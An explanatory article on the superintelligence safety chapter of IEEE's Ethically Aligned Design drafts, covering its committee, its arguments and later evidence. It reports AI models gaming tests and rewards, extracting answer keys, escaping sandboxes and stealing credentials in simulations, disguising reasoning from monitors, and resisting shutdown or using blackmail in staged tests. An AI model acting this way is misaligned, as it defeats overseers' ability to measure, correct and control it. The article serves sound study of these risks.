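# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its chapter on general and superintelligent AI

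## What Ethically Aligned Design is and who wrote it

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a set of ethics recommendations for artificial intelligence. Volunteers wrote it under the auspices of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society whose technical standards include the one behind Wi-Fi. They issued drafts for public comment in December 2016 and December 2017, and a First Edition in 2019. Much of the text concerns AI that people were already building, such as driverless cars, care robots, medical diagnosis software and systems that handle personal data. The two drafts, but not the First Edition, also had a chapter on AI that nobody had yet built, called "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)".

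Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs comparably to humans across intellectual tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best human minds in practically every field. The chapter takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and cites his 2014 book *Superintelligence* several times. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, rather than to a single user or bystander, such as a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car. The 2016 chapter does not use the word "catastrophe", but it describes unintended behaviour that becomes "increasingly dangerous" as systems grow more capable, and AI that might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

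Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or society intend. The 2016 draft of Ethically Aligned Design uses the word in both senses. The executive summary says AI should match people's moral values and ethical principles. The AGI chapter treats alignment as an engineering problem, discussing how hard different kinds of system would be to align with "the interests of the operators". A system could be perfectly aligned with its operators and still do harm if they want something harmful.

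### IEEE, its standards and its discussion papers

IEEE calls itself the world's largest technical professional organisation. When the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2016, IEEE had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries. It publishes journals, holds conferences and writes standards through its Standards Association, which had over 1,900 active standards and more than 650 in development by the time of the First Edition in 2019. IEEE's reach attracted some of the volunteers. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who co-chaired the committee on general principles, welcomed the programme in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016) because nearly all earlier efforts in AI ethics had been national.

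The Standards Association produces documents in two quite different ways. One is a standards project, in which a working group drafts requirements or procedures and IEEE approves the text as a formal standard under set rules for reaching consensus. Until approval, the project's number starts with a "P", as in P7000. Once the standard is approved, engineers can build to it, and a customer or regulator can ask whether they did.

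Industry Connections, the programme that produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, works at an earlier stage than standards development. IEEE describes it as a place where organisations and individuals "hone and refine their thinking" about new technology, sometimes as a first step towards a standard. Participants publish their opinions, and anyone may choose to adopt parts of the result. According to IEEE, the volunteer body behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative, also encouraged its members to propose standards projects based on their committee work. The resulting projects make up the P7000 series.

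IEEE stated that the drafts were neither a standard nor its own opinion. The 2016 draft is marked "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", and its disclaimer describes it as "not a position, or policy statement, or formal report". A year later, IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second draft stated that the recommendations "do not represent a position or the views of IEEE" and give the informed opinions of committee members. The 2016 disclaimer also states that the members might not have reached final consensus, and that being listed on a committee does not imply endorsement of its text.

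The First Edition has a somewhat higher standing than the drafts. It still presents its authors' own views and keeps the disclaimer about IEEE's official position. But the Standards Association's Board of Governors, its highest governing body, passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the work to businesses, governments and the public for consideration and guidance. No such resolution accompanied the drafts, and the AGI chapter appeared only in the drafts, so the chapter does not support a claim that "IEEE recommends" something about superintelligence.

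### The three versions

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a set of slides by a senior director of the Standards Association, dates the first discussions to late 2015. The public launch followed in April 2016. According to IEEE's own account, the initiative's founders wanted to "move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded intelligent machines, and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation and reduce fear. A committee chapter on how very capable AI might go dangerously wrong is slightly odd in a project meant partly to calm people down.

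Winfield recalled that the committees worked to a demanding timetable, meeting mostly by phone and once in person, in The Hague at the end of August 2016. He credited the pace to the programme's executive director, John Havens, a writer on technology and well-being. The participants included engineers, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats, and Winfield guessed that about 40% were women. But IEEE acknowledged in the draft that most members came from North America and Europe.

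The first draft came out on 13 December 2016, about eight months after the launch. Over one hundred people contributed to it. It has eight sections, each from a separate committee:

- general principles
- embedding values in autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- the safety of AGI and superintelligence
- personal data
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
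- law

IEEE asked for comments by 6 March 2017 and received more than two hundred pages of them.

For the second draft, in December 2017, the committees revised the eight sections and added five more, for a total of thirteen. The new subjects included mixed reality and affective computing, the study of machines that recognise or simulate emotion. IEEE put the membership at more than 250 by then, with newcomers from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and counted over 120 issues and recommendations, up from over eighty. The AGI chapter stayed in, with some changes of wording. The programme also adopted the phrase "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS, in this draft to replace "artificial intelligence", a change the First Edition later explained by calling "AI" vague. The First Edition proposed calling a system intelligent if it uses algorithms and data on complex problems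 and can improve by evaluating its past decisions. It proposed calling a system autonomous within a given domain if the system can still do its tasks when conditions in that domain change.

The second draft drew more than three hundred pages of comments. The First Edition followed in 2019 with eleven chapters and eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. The 2016 draft had four principles and the 2017 draft five. By 2019 IEEE was crediting more than a thousand experts with the work, but that figure covers the whole programme, not individual chapters.

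### From issue to candidate recommendation

The 2016 committees used a common format. They first stated an "issue" as a question or a problem. Under "background", they explained why it mattered and pointed to earlier work. They then gave one or more "candidate recommendations", and some sections also listed further reading.

For example, the first issue in the section on general principles is "How can we ensure that AI/AS do not infringe human rights?" (AI/AS was the 2016 abbreviation for "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems".) In the background to this issue, the committee cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, several United Nations conventions and the Geneva Conventions, and drew three demands from them. Designers and operators should respect rights, dignity and cultural diversity. Systems must be verifiably safe and secure for as long as they operate. When a system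 causes harm, it must always be possible to find the root cause. The candidate recommendations are that governance frameworks, including standards and regulatory bodies, should oversee safety assurance and accident investigation, and that someone should develop a method for translating legal obligations into policy and technical considerations.

The committee did not say who should set up these bodies, which country's law would apply, or how to verify that a system is safe over its whole life. Other sections address more specific audiences. The AGI committee directed most of its advice to AI research teams and the institutions that employ them, so a reader can at least check whether they did what the committee asked.

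IEEE explained in 2016 that the authors called their recommendations "candidate" so as not to imply that they were final. With the second draft, IEEE announced that a new organising committee would draw up criteria, and that the committees would then vote on every candidate recommendation under the Standards Association's consensus procedures. In 2019 IEEE reported that a vetting process had taken place and that the text could now "speak of 'recommendations' without any further restriction". The edition that dropped the word "candidate" did not include the AGI committee's proposals, so on the published record they are still candidates.

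### The AGI committee and its reception

The AGI committee had six members in December 2016. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Mallah, director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Mallah was also director of advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics, which makes software for organising business data. IEEE still listed both men as the committee's chairs in 2019.

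The other four worked at universities:

- Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in the theory of computing at the University of California, Berkeley
- Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell
- Carrick Flynn, a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group
- Roman Yampolskiy, an associate professor who directed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville

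MIRI was a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its staff worked on the theory of alignment for AI more intelligent than people, studying how to specify goals for such a system and how to keep it from resisting correction. FLI is a non-governmental organisation that works on a wider range of issues. Mallah's biography in the draft describes work towards robust, safe and beneficial AI in the short and long term, through analysis, organisation, research direction and advocacy, on subjects from unemployment to "deep value alignment". MIRI's work was more technical than FLI's, but both groups took seriously the possibility that advanced AI could endanger everyone.

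The chapter's references reflect these backgrounds. The committee cited papers by two of its own members, Christiano and Yampolskiy, and linked to two works on MIRI's website, one of them a 2008 essay on AI and global risk by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Such overlap is to be expected because the field was small then, and the committee also cited work from outside this group, including a 2008 blog post by the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Still, the chapter is better evidence of what AI safety researchers thought in 2016 than of what electrical engineers did.

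These researchers also had influence beyond one committee. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons and sat on the programme's executive committee. Bourgon served on the committee on embedding values with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of FLI. Two researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to human survival, were on the general principles committee. In the draft, IEEE thanked the centre and MIRI for "seminal efforts" on AI ethics.

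When the first draft appeared, one person who followed AI safety remarked in an online discussion, with evident surprise, that an IEEE document had a section on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that the document thanked MIRI by name. The surprise is understandable, because concern about superintelligence had come largely from philosophers and a few small non-profits, and many established AI researchers dismissed it. Ethically Aligned Design, published by a society of several hundred thousand engineers, gave the subject its own chapter alongside chapters on privacy and law.

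A researcher from the Cambridge centre replied that people who cared about the subject had simply turned up. According to the researcher, several people besides the six listed had worked on the section at the meeting in The Hague, including Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher. The researcher was confident that the section would have been terrible without such people. The researcher had helped to write it, but this account fits the membership lists and Winfield's point that anyone who cared about the issues could ask to join the programme.

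One participant in the discussion thought the document as a whole read more like a list of things for a conscientious developer of drones or driverless cars to consider than a guide to building a safe superintelligence. Another saw little in it beyond fashionable phrases and a wish to regulate. These few comments do not show what the field as a whole thought of the draft, and even the friendlier commenters said more about the existence of the AGI chapter than about its arguments.

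## Why the chapter expects capable AI to be dangerous and hard to fix late

Both drafts of the AGI committee's chapter claim that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, and that developers may find it hard to add safety to a capable system once they have built it. Much of the chapter's advice to research teams depends on these two technical claims. In 2016 the committee could support them with thought experiments, small demonstrations and analogies from other fields. Evidence from large working systems came later, much of it in 2025 and 2026.

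### When the objective is wrong

The committee measured capability by how complex an objective a system can pursue, how autonomously, and across how many domains. In IEEE's 2016 draft, it traced the danger to an incorrect or imprecise objective function, the formula that scores outcomes for a machine-learning system. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. Suppose a designer wants a clean office and writes a formula that awards points for every minute without visible mess. The formula usually rewards what the designer wants, but it can fail to when the system finds a way to earn points that the designer never considered. A more capable system can find more of these ways.

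The committee picked out three specific failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which committee member Paul Christiano co-wrote. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more.

The system may gain control of its reward channel. A reward comes from something physical, such as a sensor, a program or a person pressing a button, and a system that can interfere with that source can raise its reward without doing the task. A machine that plays board games could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. The cleaning robot could close its eyes if it earns reward for not seeing messes. Amodei and colleagues worried most about cases where a person gives the reward, because the system then has an incentive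 to coerce that person. Researchers use "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns a system a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

The system may also fail under distributional shift, when it meets conditions unlike those in its training. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the first pet it meets with soap. It may also be confident in its mistake, so nothing alerts a human. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, cites a medical example of distributional shift from a 2018 study of software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The software had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

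The third failure is unsafe exploration. A learning system has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can sometimes add a rule against the worst outcome, such as an override that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as engineers can list the disasters in advance, which Amodei and colleagues doubted anyone could do for a system running a power grid.

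None of this requires superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios often led to speculative, imprecise discussion, and they preferred to study practical problems in current machine learning. The AGI committee used their paper to support concerns about far more capable systems, a subject they had partly avoided. But Amodei and colleagues did give reasons to expect the problems to grow. The more complex an agent and its available strategies, the more likely a workable hack exists. A system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while one that runs industrial machinery can do harm that people cannot always correct.

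### From almost any goal to resources and survival

The committee also argued that sufficiently capable systems are "likely by default" to adopt certain subgoals, including acquiring resources and preserving themselves, unless the objective function explicitly discourages this. It cited a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. These subgoals are "instrumental" because the system pursues them as a means to something else, and "convergent" because many different final goals lead to them.

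The draft gives only the conclusion. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, supply most of the reasoning, and Yampolskiy sat on the committee. Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable system chooses actions according to how well they serve some final goal.
2. Intelligence does not by itself give a system a goal that people would endorse. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
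3. Matter, energy and computing power help with nearly every goal. A system is also more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running and if nobody changes the goal.
4. So a system with almost any final goal will tend to gather resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goal, unless the goal itself counts against doing so.
5. People need many of the same resources, and people are the ones who might shut the system down or alter it.
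6. The more capable the system is, the more likely it is to win such a conflict.

Yampolskiy and Fox illustrate the point about protecting goals with an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then probably kill people, and he does not want that now. Yampolskiy and Fox also conclude that a superintelligence without values that specifically favour human well-being would monopolise the resources people need. The committee stopped at step 4, before reaching this conclusion, and did not mention extinction.

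The exception in step 4, "explicitly discourage it", will remain a research problem until somebody finds a good way to measure influence. One approach is to subtract points whenever the system gathers influence. Amodei and colleagues looked at a penalty of this kind based on empowerment, a mathematical measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings. An agent that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing a button gains at most one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone, so the penalty would be tiny despite the enormous effect. The penalty could also produce odd behaviour, such as an agent smashing a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. They thought a better measure might exist.

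### Objections to the instrumental-goal argument

Philosophers have mostly attacked the move from step 3 to step 4. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes whether something would be valuable to have from whether it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, yet most people sensibly do not try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way, because doing so would only delay the delivery.

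One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He represents an agent's desires as a function that gives a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds the agent likes better. He treats the desires as a random draw from all such functions, and asks whether a rational agent would choose a given act from *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*. An act can pass this test and still be unlikely. He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or leave more choices open later. He finds no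 general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

The finding about later choices resembles a formal result on the other side of the debate. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and use the structure of an agent's environment to argue that seeking it is usually optimal. For example, suppose one door leads to a single outcome, a second door leads to a free choice among nine others, and the agent's liking for each of the ten is random and independent. There is a 9/10 chance that the agent's favourite is behind the second door. If the single outcome is shutdown and the other nine are things the agent could do while running, an agent with random goals will prefer to stay on nine times in ten.

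A critic can dispute the calculation's assumptions that the agent's goals are random, that staying on carries no penalty, and that survival leads to the larger set of outcomes. Gallow argues that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining power, though they may coincide in a particular decision. Thorstad (2026) examines both the informal argument and theorems of this type, mainly Turner's, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and concludes that neither establishes a claim strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe.

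Other critics dispute individual steps of the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the available accounts are inadequate. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges the step about goal preservation. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. On this view, Gandhi could take the pill without being irrational in the narrow sense of choosing poor means to his ends.

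A commenter in an online discussion of the timing paper replied that AI systems may well value the future by their present standards. Such an agent maximises the expected sum over time of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), where *V*₀ is what it values now and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at a later time *t*. It counts a future change of goal as a loss, because its future self would steer towards states with low *V*₀. The commenter thought people were likely to build agents of this kind, since humans are roughly like that too. If so, goal preservation follows from the agent's design, and the argument for it need not rest on rationality alone.

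Some philosophers defend a weaker version of the whole argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least "an element of truth" in it but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that an agent can want power and still stop well short of destroying everyone else. States, for example, seek power and still care somewhat about people in other states.

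Gallow's random draw is also an odd model of how a trained system gets its goals, as he acknowledges. A company that trains a system for a task makes some goals far more likely than others. This could reduce the danger if the system learns the intended goal, but it could also increase it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively because deception earns more reward, and could acquire goals that conflict with human interests. Their argument is based on what training rewards and doesn't assume random goals.

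The committee's "likely by default" is therefore stronger than the published arguments support. Its broader claim about capability still holds, because a system can tamper with its reward without wanting to survive. If Tarsney is right about near-absolute power, the instrumental argument applies best to systems far more powerful than those anyone can test.

### What reward hacking looks like in working systems

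Early examples of reward hacking were almost comic. In one, a simulated boat circled, collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. In another, a robotic claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer would think the claw had grabbed it. Researchers have since found more serious cases in modern language models, which write software and use other programs.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives each model a set of software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The set has more than one hundred tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task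 disallowed. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests used to grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
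|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It cautioned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions.

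Explicit instructions may not help much. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR table in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to "reward hack". The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test made of tasks that a model cannot pass honestly, found the same pattern except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found less cheating among more capable models. The exploits have clearly become more sophisticated. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode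 it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. MIRI's survey does report the less alarming results, even though MIRI has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

This distinction matters because the committee's claim was about danger, not how often models cheat. A model that cheats half as often as its predecessor can still be more dangerous if it cheats by breaking into other people's computers. Rogero reports that a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models which learned to hack their rewards became much more prone to other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

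Anthropic researchers later took the idea further in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a large model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments from real production use that they knew to be hackable. In simulations based on real security incidents, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key, even after describing that infrastructure as real. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. A checkpoint of the same model saved before the reward-hacking training never carried out an unauthorised attack in their tests.

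That comparison makes the experiment more informative than a list of incidents, because the two versions differ mainly in the training between them. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce the same result, since the researchers chose the environments because they were hackable. They describe the model as a plausible proxy for one trained by a company that had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

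The results also offer mixed evidence on the instrumental-goal argument. Hacker-Opus acquired credentials and access as a means to a high score, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of a drive for reward beyond the current episode, and the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Evidence of self-preservation comes mainly from staged tests, including scenarios described by Anthropic (2026) in which models used blackmail to avoid shutdown. Researchers construct such scenarios to look for misconduct, so they show what a model can do under pressure but are weak evidence of what it does by default.

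### C strings and brains

The committee's second, more cautious claim was that retrofitting safety into more capable systems "may be difficult". It reasoned that some ways of building AI produce systems that are much easier to align than others, and that a team may struggle to change its method late in development.

The first comes from the programming language C. A string is a piece of text, and C marks its end with a zero byte, called a null terminator. "Cat" takes four bytes, three for the letters and one for the zero. C's designers could instead have used a length prefix, storing the number 3 before the letters. A one-byte prefix takes no more room than the terminator, but one byte can only count to 255. Longer strings would need a larger prefix, at a time when computers had very little memory. Programs would also have to update the count whenever the text changed. The committee attributed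 the choice to "memory efficiency and code elegance".

A buffer overflow can happen when a program copies text into a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for data. Say the program has reserved 8 bytes for a user name. C's basic copying routine copies bytes until it reaches the zero that marks the end of the text, and it has no information about the buffer's size. If a user types 20 characters, the routine writes 21 bytes, and the last 13 overwrite whatever follows the buffer in memory. That might include the address of the instruction the program should run next, in which case an attacker who picks those bytes carefully can take over the program.

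The committee wrote that C's designers could "perhaps" have avoided the problem by thinking about security early, and the "perhaps" is justified. A length prefix, which records how long the incoming text is, would have made overruns easier to prevent, but programmers would still have had to write a check comparing that length with the size of the buffer. C programs can also overrun lists of numbers in the same way as text.

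C's string convention was hard to change later because operating systems, libraries and applications all used it to pass text to each other. A program that switched to a different form could no longer exchange text with the rest. Companies often replace one AI model with another, so the comparison works better for methods than for individual models, and the committee did write about "development methodology". An industry that has built its hardware, software and expertise around one way of training AI cannot easily move to another, even if the other would be easier to make safe.

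The second comparison is with the brain. Natural selection made brains by hill climbing, which kept small changes that improved reproduction and discarded most others. The result didn't have to be understandable to anyone. Programmers "refactor" code when they reorganise it without changing what it does. The committee thought it would be quite a feat of engineering to refactor a brain so that its owner would be trustworthy with vast resources and unchecked power. It expected AI made by brute-force search to be similarly hard to align, and real AI to fall between that extreme and the opposite one of perfectly rational and understandable systems.

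Today's large models are well towards the brain's end of that range. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time to improve a score, and the committee named it as an example of hill climbing. But unlike natural selection, AI developers can choose the training data, save copies of the model during training, and repeat the training with one thing changed, as Anthropic's researchers did with Hacker-Opus. So the brain comparison is a good reason to expect opaque systems, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody can correct them.

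### Safe by design

The committee concluded from these comparisons that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that external precautions should be unnecessary if everything goes according to plan. In the draft's example, a system has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but cannot do so because its possible actions are limited. The operators may be safe for now, but the system is not safe by design, because only those limits protect them.

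The committee still wanted teams to use confinement ("boxes"), monitors, tripwires and restrictions on actions, but as fail-safes for a system that already behaves well. A tripwire is a deliberate vulnerability that a well-behaved system would not exploit, and it raises an alarm if the system does. The draft does not explain at length why such measures should be secondary, but the works it cites do. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a tripwire, avoid it and do something less obvious instead. Yampolskiy and Fox called confinement a stopgap, since an intelligence greater than ours might persuade a human guard to let it out. Both warnings imply that external restrictions become less effective as capability grows, which is also when the committee expected the danger to increase.

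The rule also has a practical weakness. Engineers can verify a restriction, such as the lack of an internet connection, much more easily than they can establish that a system has no incentive to manipulate anyone. A team that wrongly believed its model was safe by design might relax precautions it still needed.

### Whether later safety training counts against the claim

Modern practice looks at first like a counterexample to the claim about retrofitting, because developers add much of a model's good behaviour after building much of its capability. They first train a large language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further, often using human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and behave as a helpful assistant. The resulting assistants are far more useful and better behaved than the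 pretrained models, and developers didn't have to redesign the network.

The committee could answer that this later training is not really a retrofit, because developers plan it from the start as part of the method. In a true retrofit, a team would find a serious fault in a highly capable system and try to remove it without starting again. Some of the recent evidence comes close to that case.

In the November 2025 study, Anthropic used human feedback, the standard way of improving an assistant's behaviour, to train models that had learned to hack rewards. Rogero reports that this removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that when it does so it is following instructions and does not learn to break rules. This changes the training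 that would otherwise cause the fault, so its success fits the committee's advice to deal with safety early. The method also has gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that common interventions can leave misalignment hidden until particular contexts trigger it.

Penalising bad behaviour can make it harder to detect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can scan this text for signs of cheating. Rogero cites a 2025 OpenAI study, which found that when developers make this monitoring part of the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and continue cheating. OpenAI has since reported that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward. A model that does this may behave well because it expects a check, so its behaviour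 in tests is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

Anthropic had a version of this problem with its own models. After the security incidents of 2026, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe, and wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports, from a user's experience, that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed misaligned, much more so than Anthropic's published descriptions had led the writer to expect. That is one researcher's impression, but it concerns models that had been through extensive safety training.

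Later training is therefore evidence against a strong version of the second claim, that developers could add little safety to a capable model. It is much weaker evidence against the committee's version, because developers can change a great deal of behaviour late but have trouble establishing that the change holds in situations they did not test. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

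## What the chapter asks of technical teams

The AGI committee followed its warnings with a list of goals for AI research teams. By the 2017 draft the list had seven entries, the last two of them new that year:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Make systems transparent, so that operators can understand their reasoning.
3. Build safe and secure environments for developing and testing systems that might be unsafe.
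4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs or unfamiliar conditions.
5. Make systems corrigible, so that operators can shut them down and change them.
6. Find ways for systems to learn goals from human feedback.
7. Build in enough knowledge for systems to foresee the side effects of their actions.

The committee addressed the list to every AI research team, including those with no plans to build AGI. It wanted teams to put significantly more effort into safety research as their systems became more capable. It did not suggest an amount, such as a share of staff or computing power, so an outsider cannot easily check whether a company has done this.

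### The safety mindset

The committee wanted teams to cultivate a "safety mindset", an idea it took from Bruce Schneier's 2008 blog post on computer security. Most engineers ask how to make a product work, but a good security engineer also asks how somebody could misuse it or make it fail. Schneier's example is a children's ant farm that came without ants. The buyer sent the company a card with an address, and the company posted live ants to it. Schneier noticed that a stranger could use the card to have ants sent to any address.

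The same habit applies to an off switch for an AI agent. An engineer would naturally test whether the agent stops when its operator sends the command, but a security engineer would also ask who else could send it.

The committee thought that teams could understand many safety problems better by studying adversarial examples, and cited work by Christiano. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system err, such as a photograph with faint added noise that makes image software misidentify an animal. Software can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on most of those an attacker has prepared, so a good average score is weak evidence of how it will do in the worst case. In computer security the attacker is a person, but the committee was also worried about a system whose own search for a high score leads it to the cases its designers overlooked.

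### Safety research, transparency and test environments

For research on concrete problems, the committee pointed to the paper by Amodei and colleagues and to MIRI's 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The agenda covers ways to limit a system's impact on its surroundings and to remove its incentives to gather power or avoid shutdown. The committee also cited research led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley on robots that learn what people want.

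Few people did this work in 2016, but it has since become a substantial field. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites ten experimental papers published since 2024 on just one part of the field, shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight.

On transparency, IEEE's 2016 draft asks teams to share tools for debugging and understanding AI. Its second request, which nobody has met for a large language model, is that teams understand how and why a system works in enough detail to ensure that it avoids the failures described earlier, even after a sudden gain in capability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world.

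Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network while it runs. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a pattern. They cannot yet use these methods to show that a whole model is free of a given dangerous tendency.

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, which is much easier, but the text may leave out factors that influenced the model's behavior. Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to label the reasons agents gave for not shutting down, and cautioned that the labels do not establish an agent's underlying motivation. On one set of programming tasks, 52% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Developers also need to use this method with restraint, given OpenAI's finding about disguised reasoning.

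On test environments, the committee cited papers on "boxing" by Babcock and colleagues and by Yampolskiy. Developers now commonly run AI agents in sandboxes, computer environments with restricted access to other systems. A capable agent can break out of a sandbox, as Anthropic's Hacker-Opus did in simulation.

Biyani and colleagues avoided much of this risk in their benchmark tests. They showed each model a recording of a partly finished task, inserted a shutdown request, and noted its response. They did not carry out the model's commands, so a model that refused to stop could not damage anything. A model may still recognise that it is being tested. Outside judges found the tests significantly harder to recognise when the recordings came from real developers' conversations than when they came from benchmark tasks. So a team has to choose how much realism to give up for security. The transparency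 goal partly concerns what happens when a system leaves the small, secure environment.

### Failing gracefully

A system fails gracefully if it does little harm when something goes wrong. Software that reads chest X-rays, for instance, could flag a scan unlike any it was trained on and pass it to a doctor. The committee wanted systems to fail gracefully in response to hostile inputs, unfamiliar data, unexpected rapid gains in capability and other large changes of context. It cited work by Siddiqui and colleagues on detecting anomalies, which engineers already worked on for ordinary software. IEEE later created a standard for fail-safe engineering, the older discipline behind many of these ideas.

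Language models cope with unfamiliar situations much better than most systems of 2016 did. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned what theft is and would not steal a garden snake. Such a model is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake merely because its training never mentioned albino snakes. Thorstad does not claim that models handle every new situation well.

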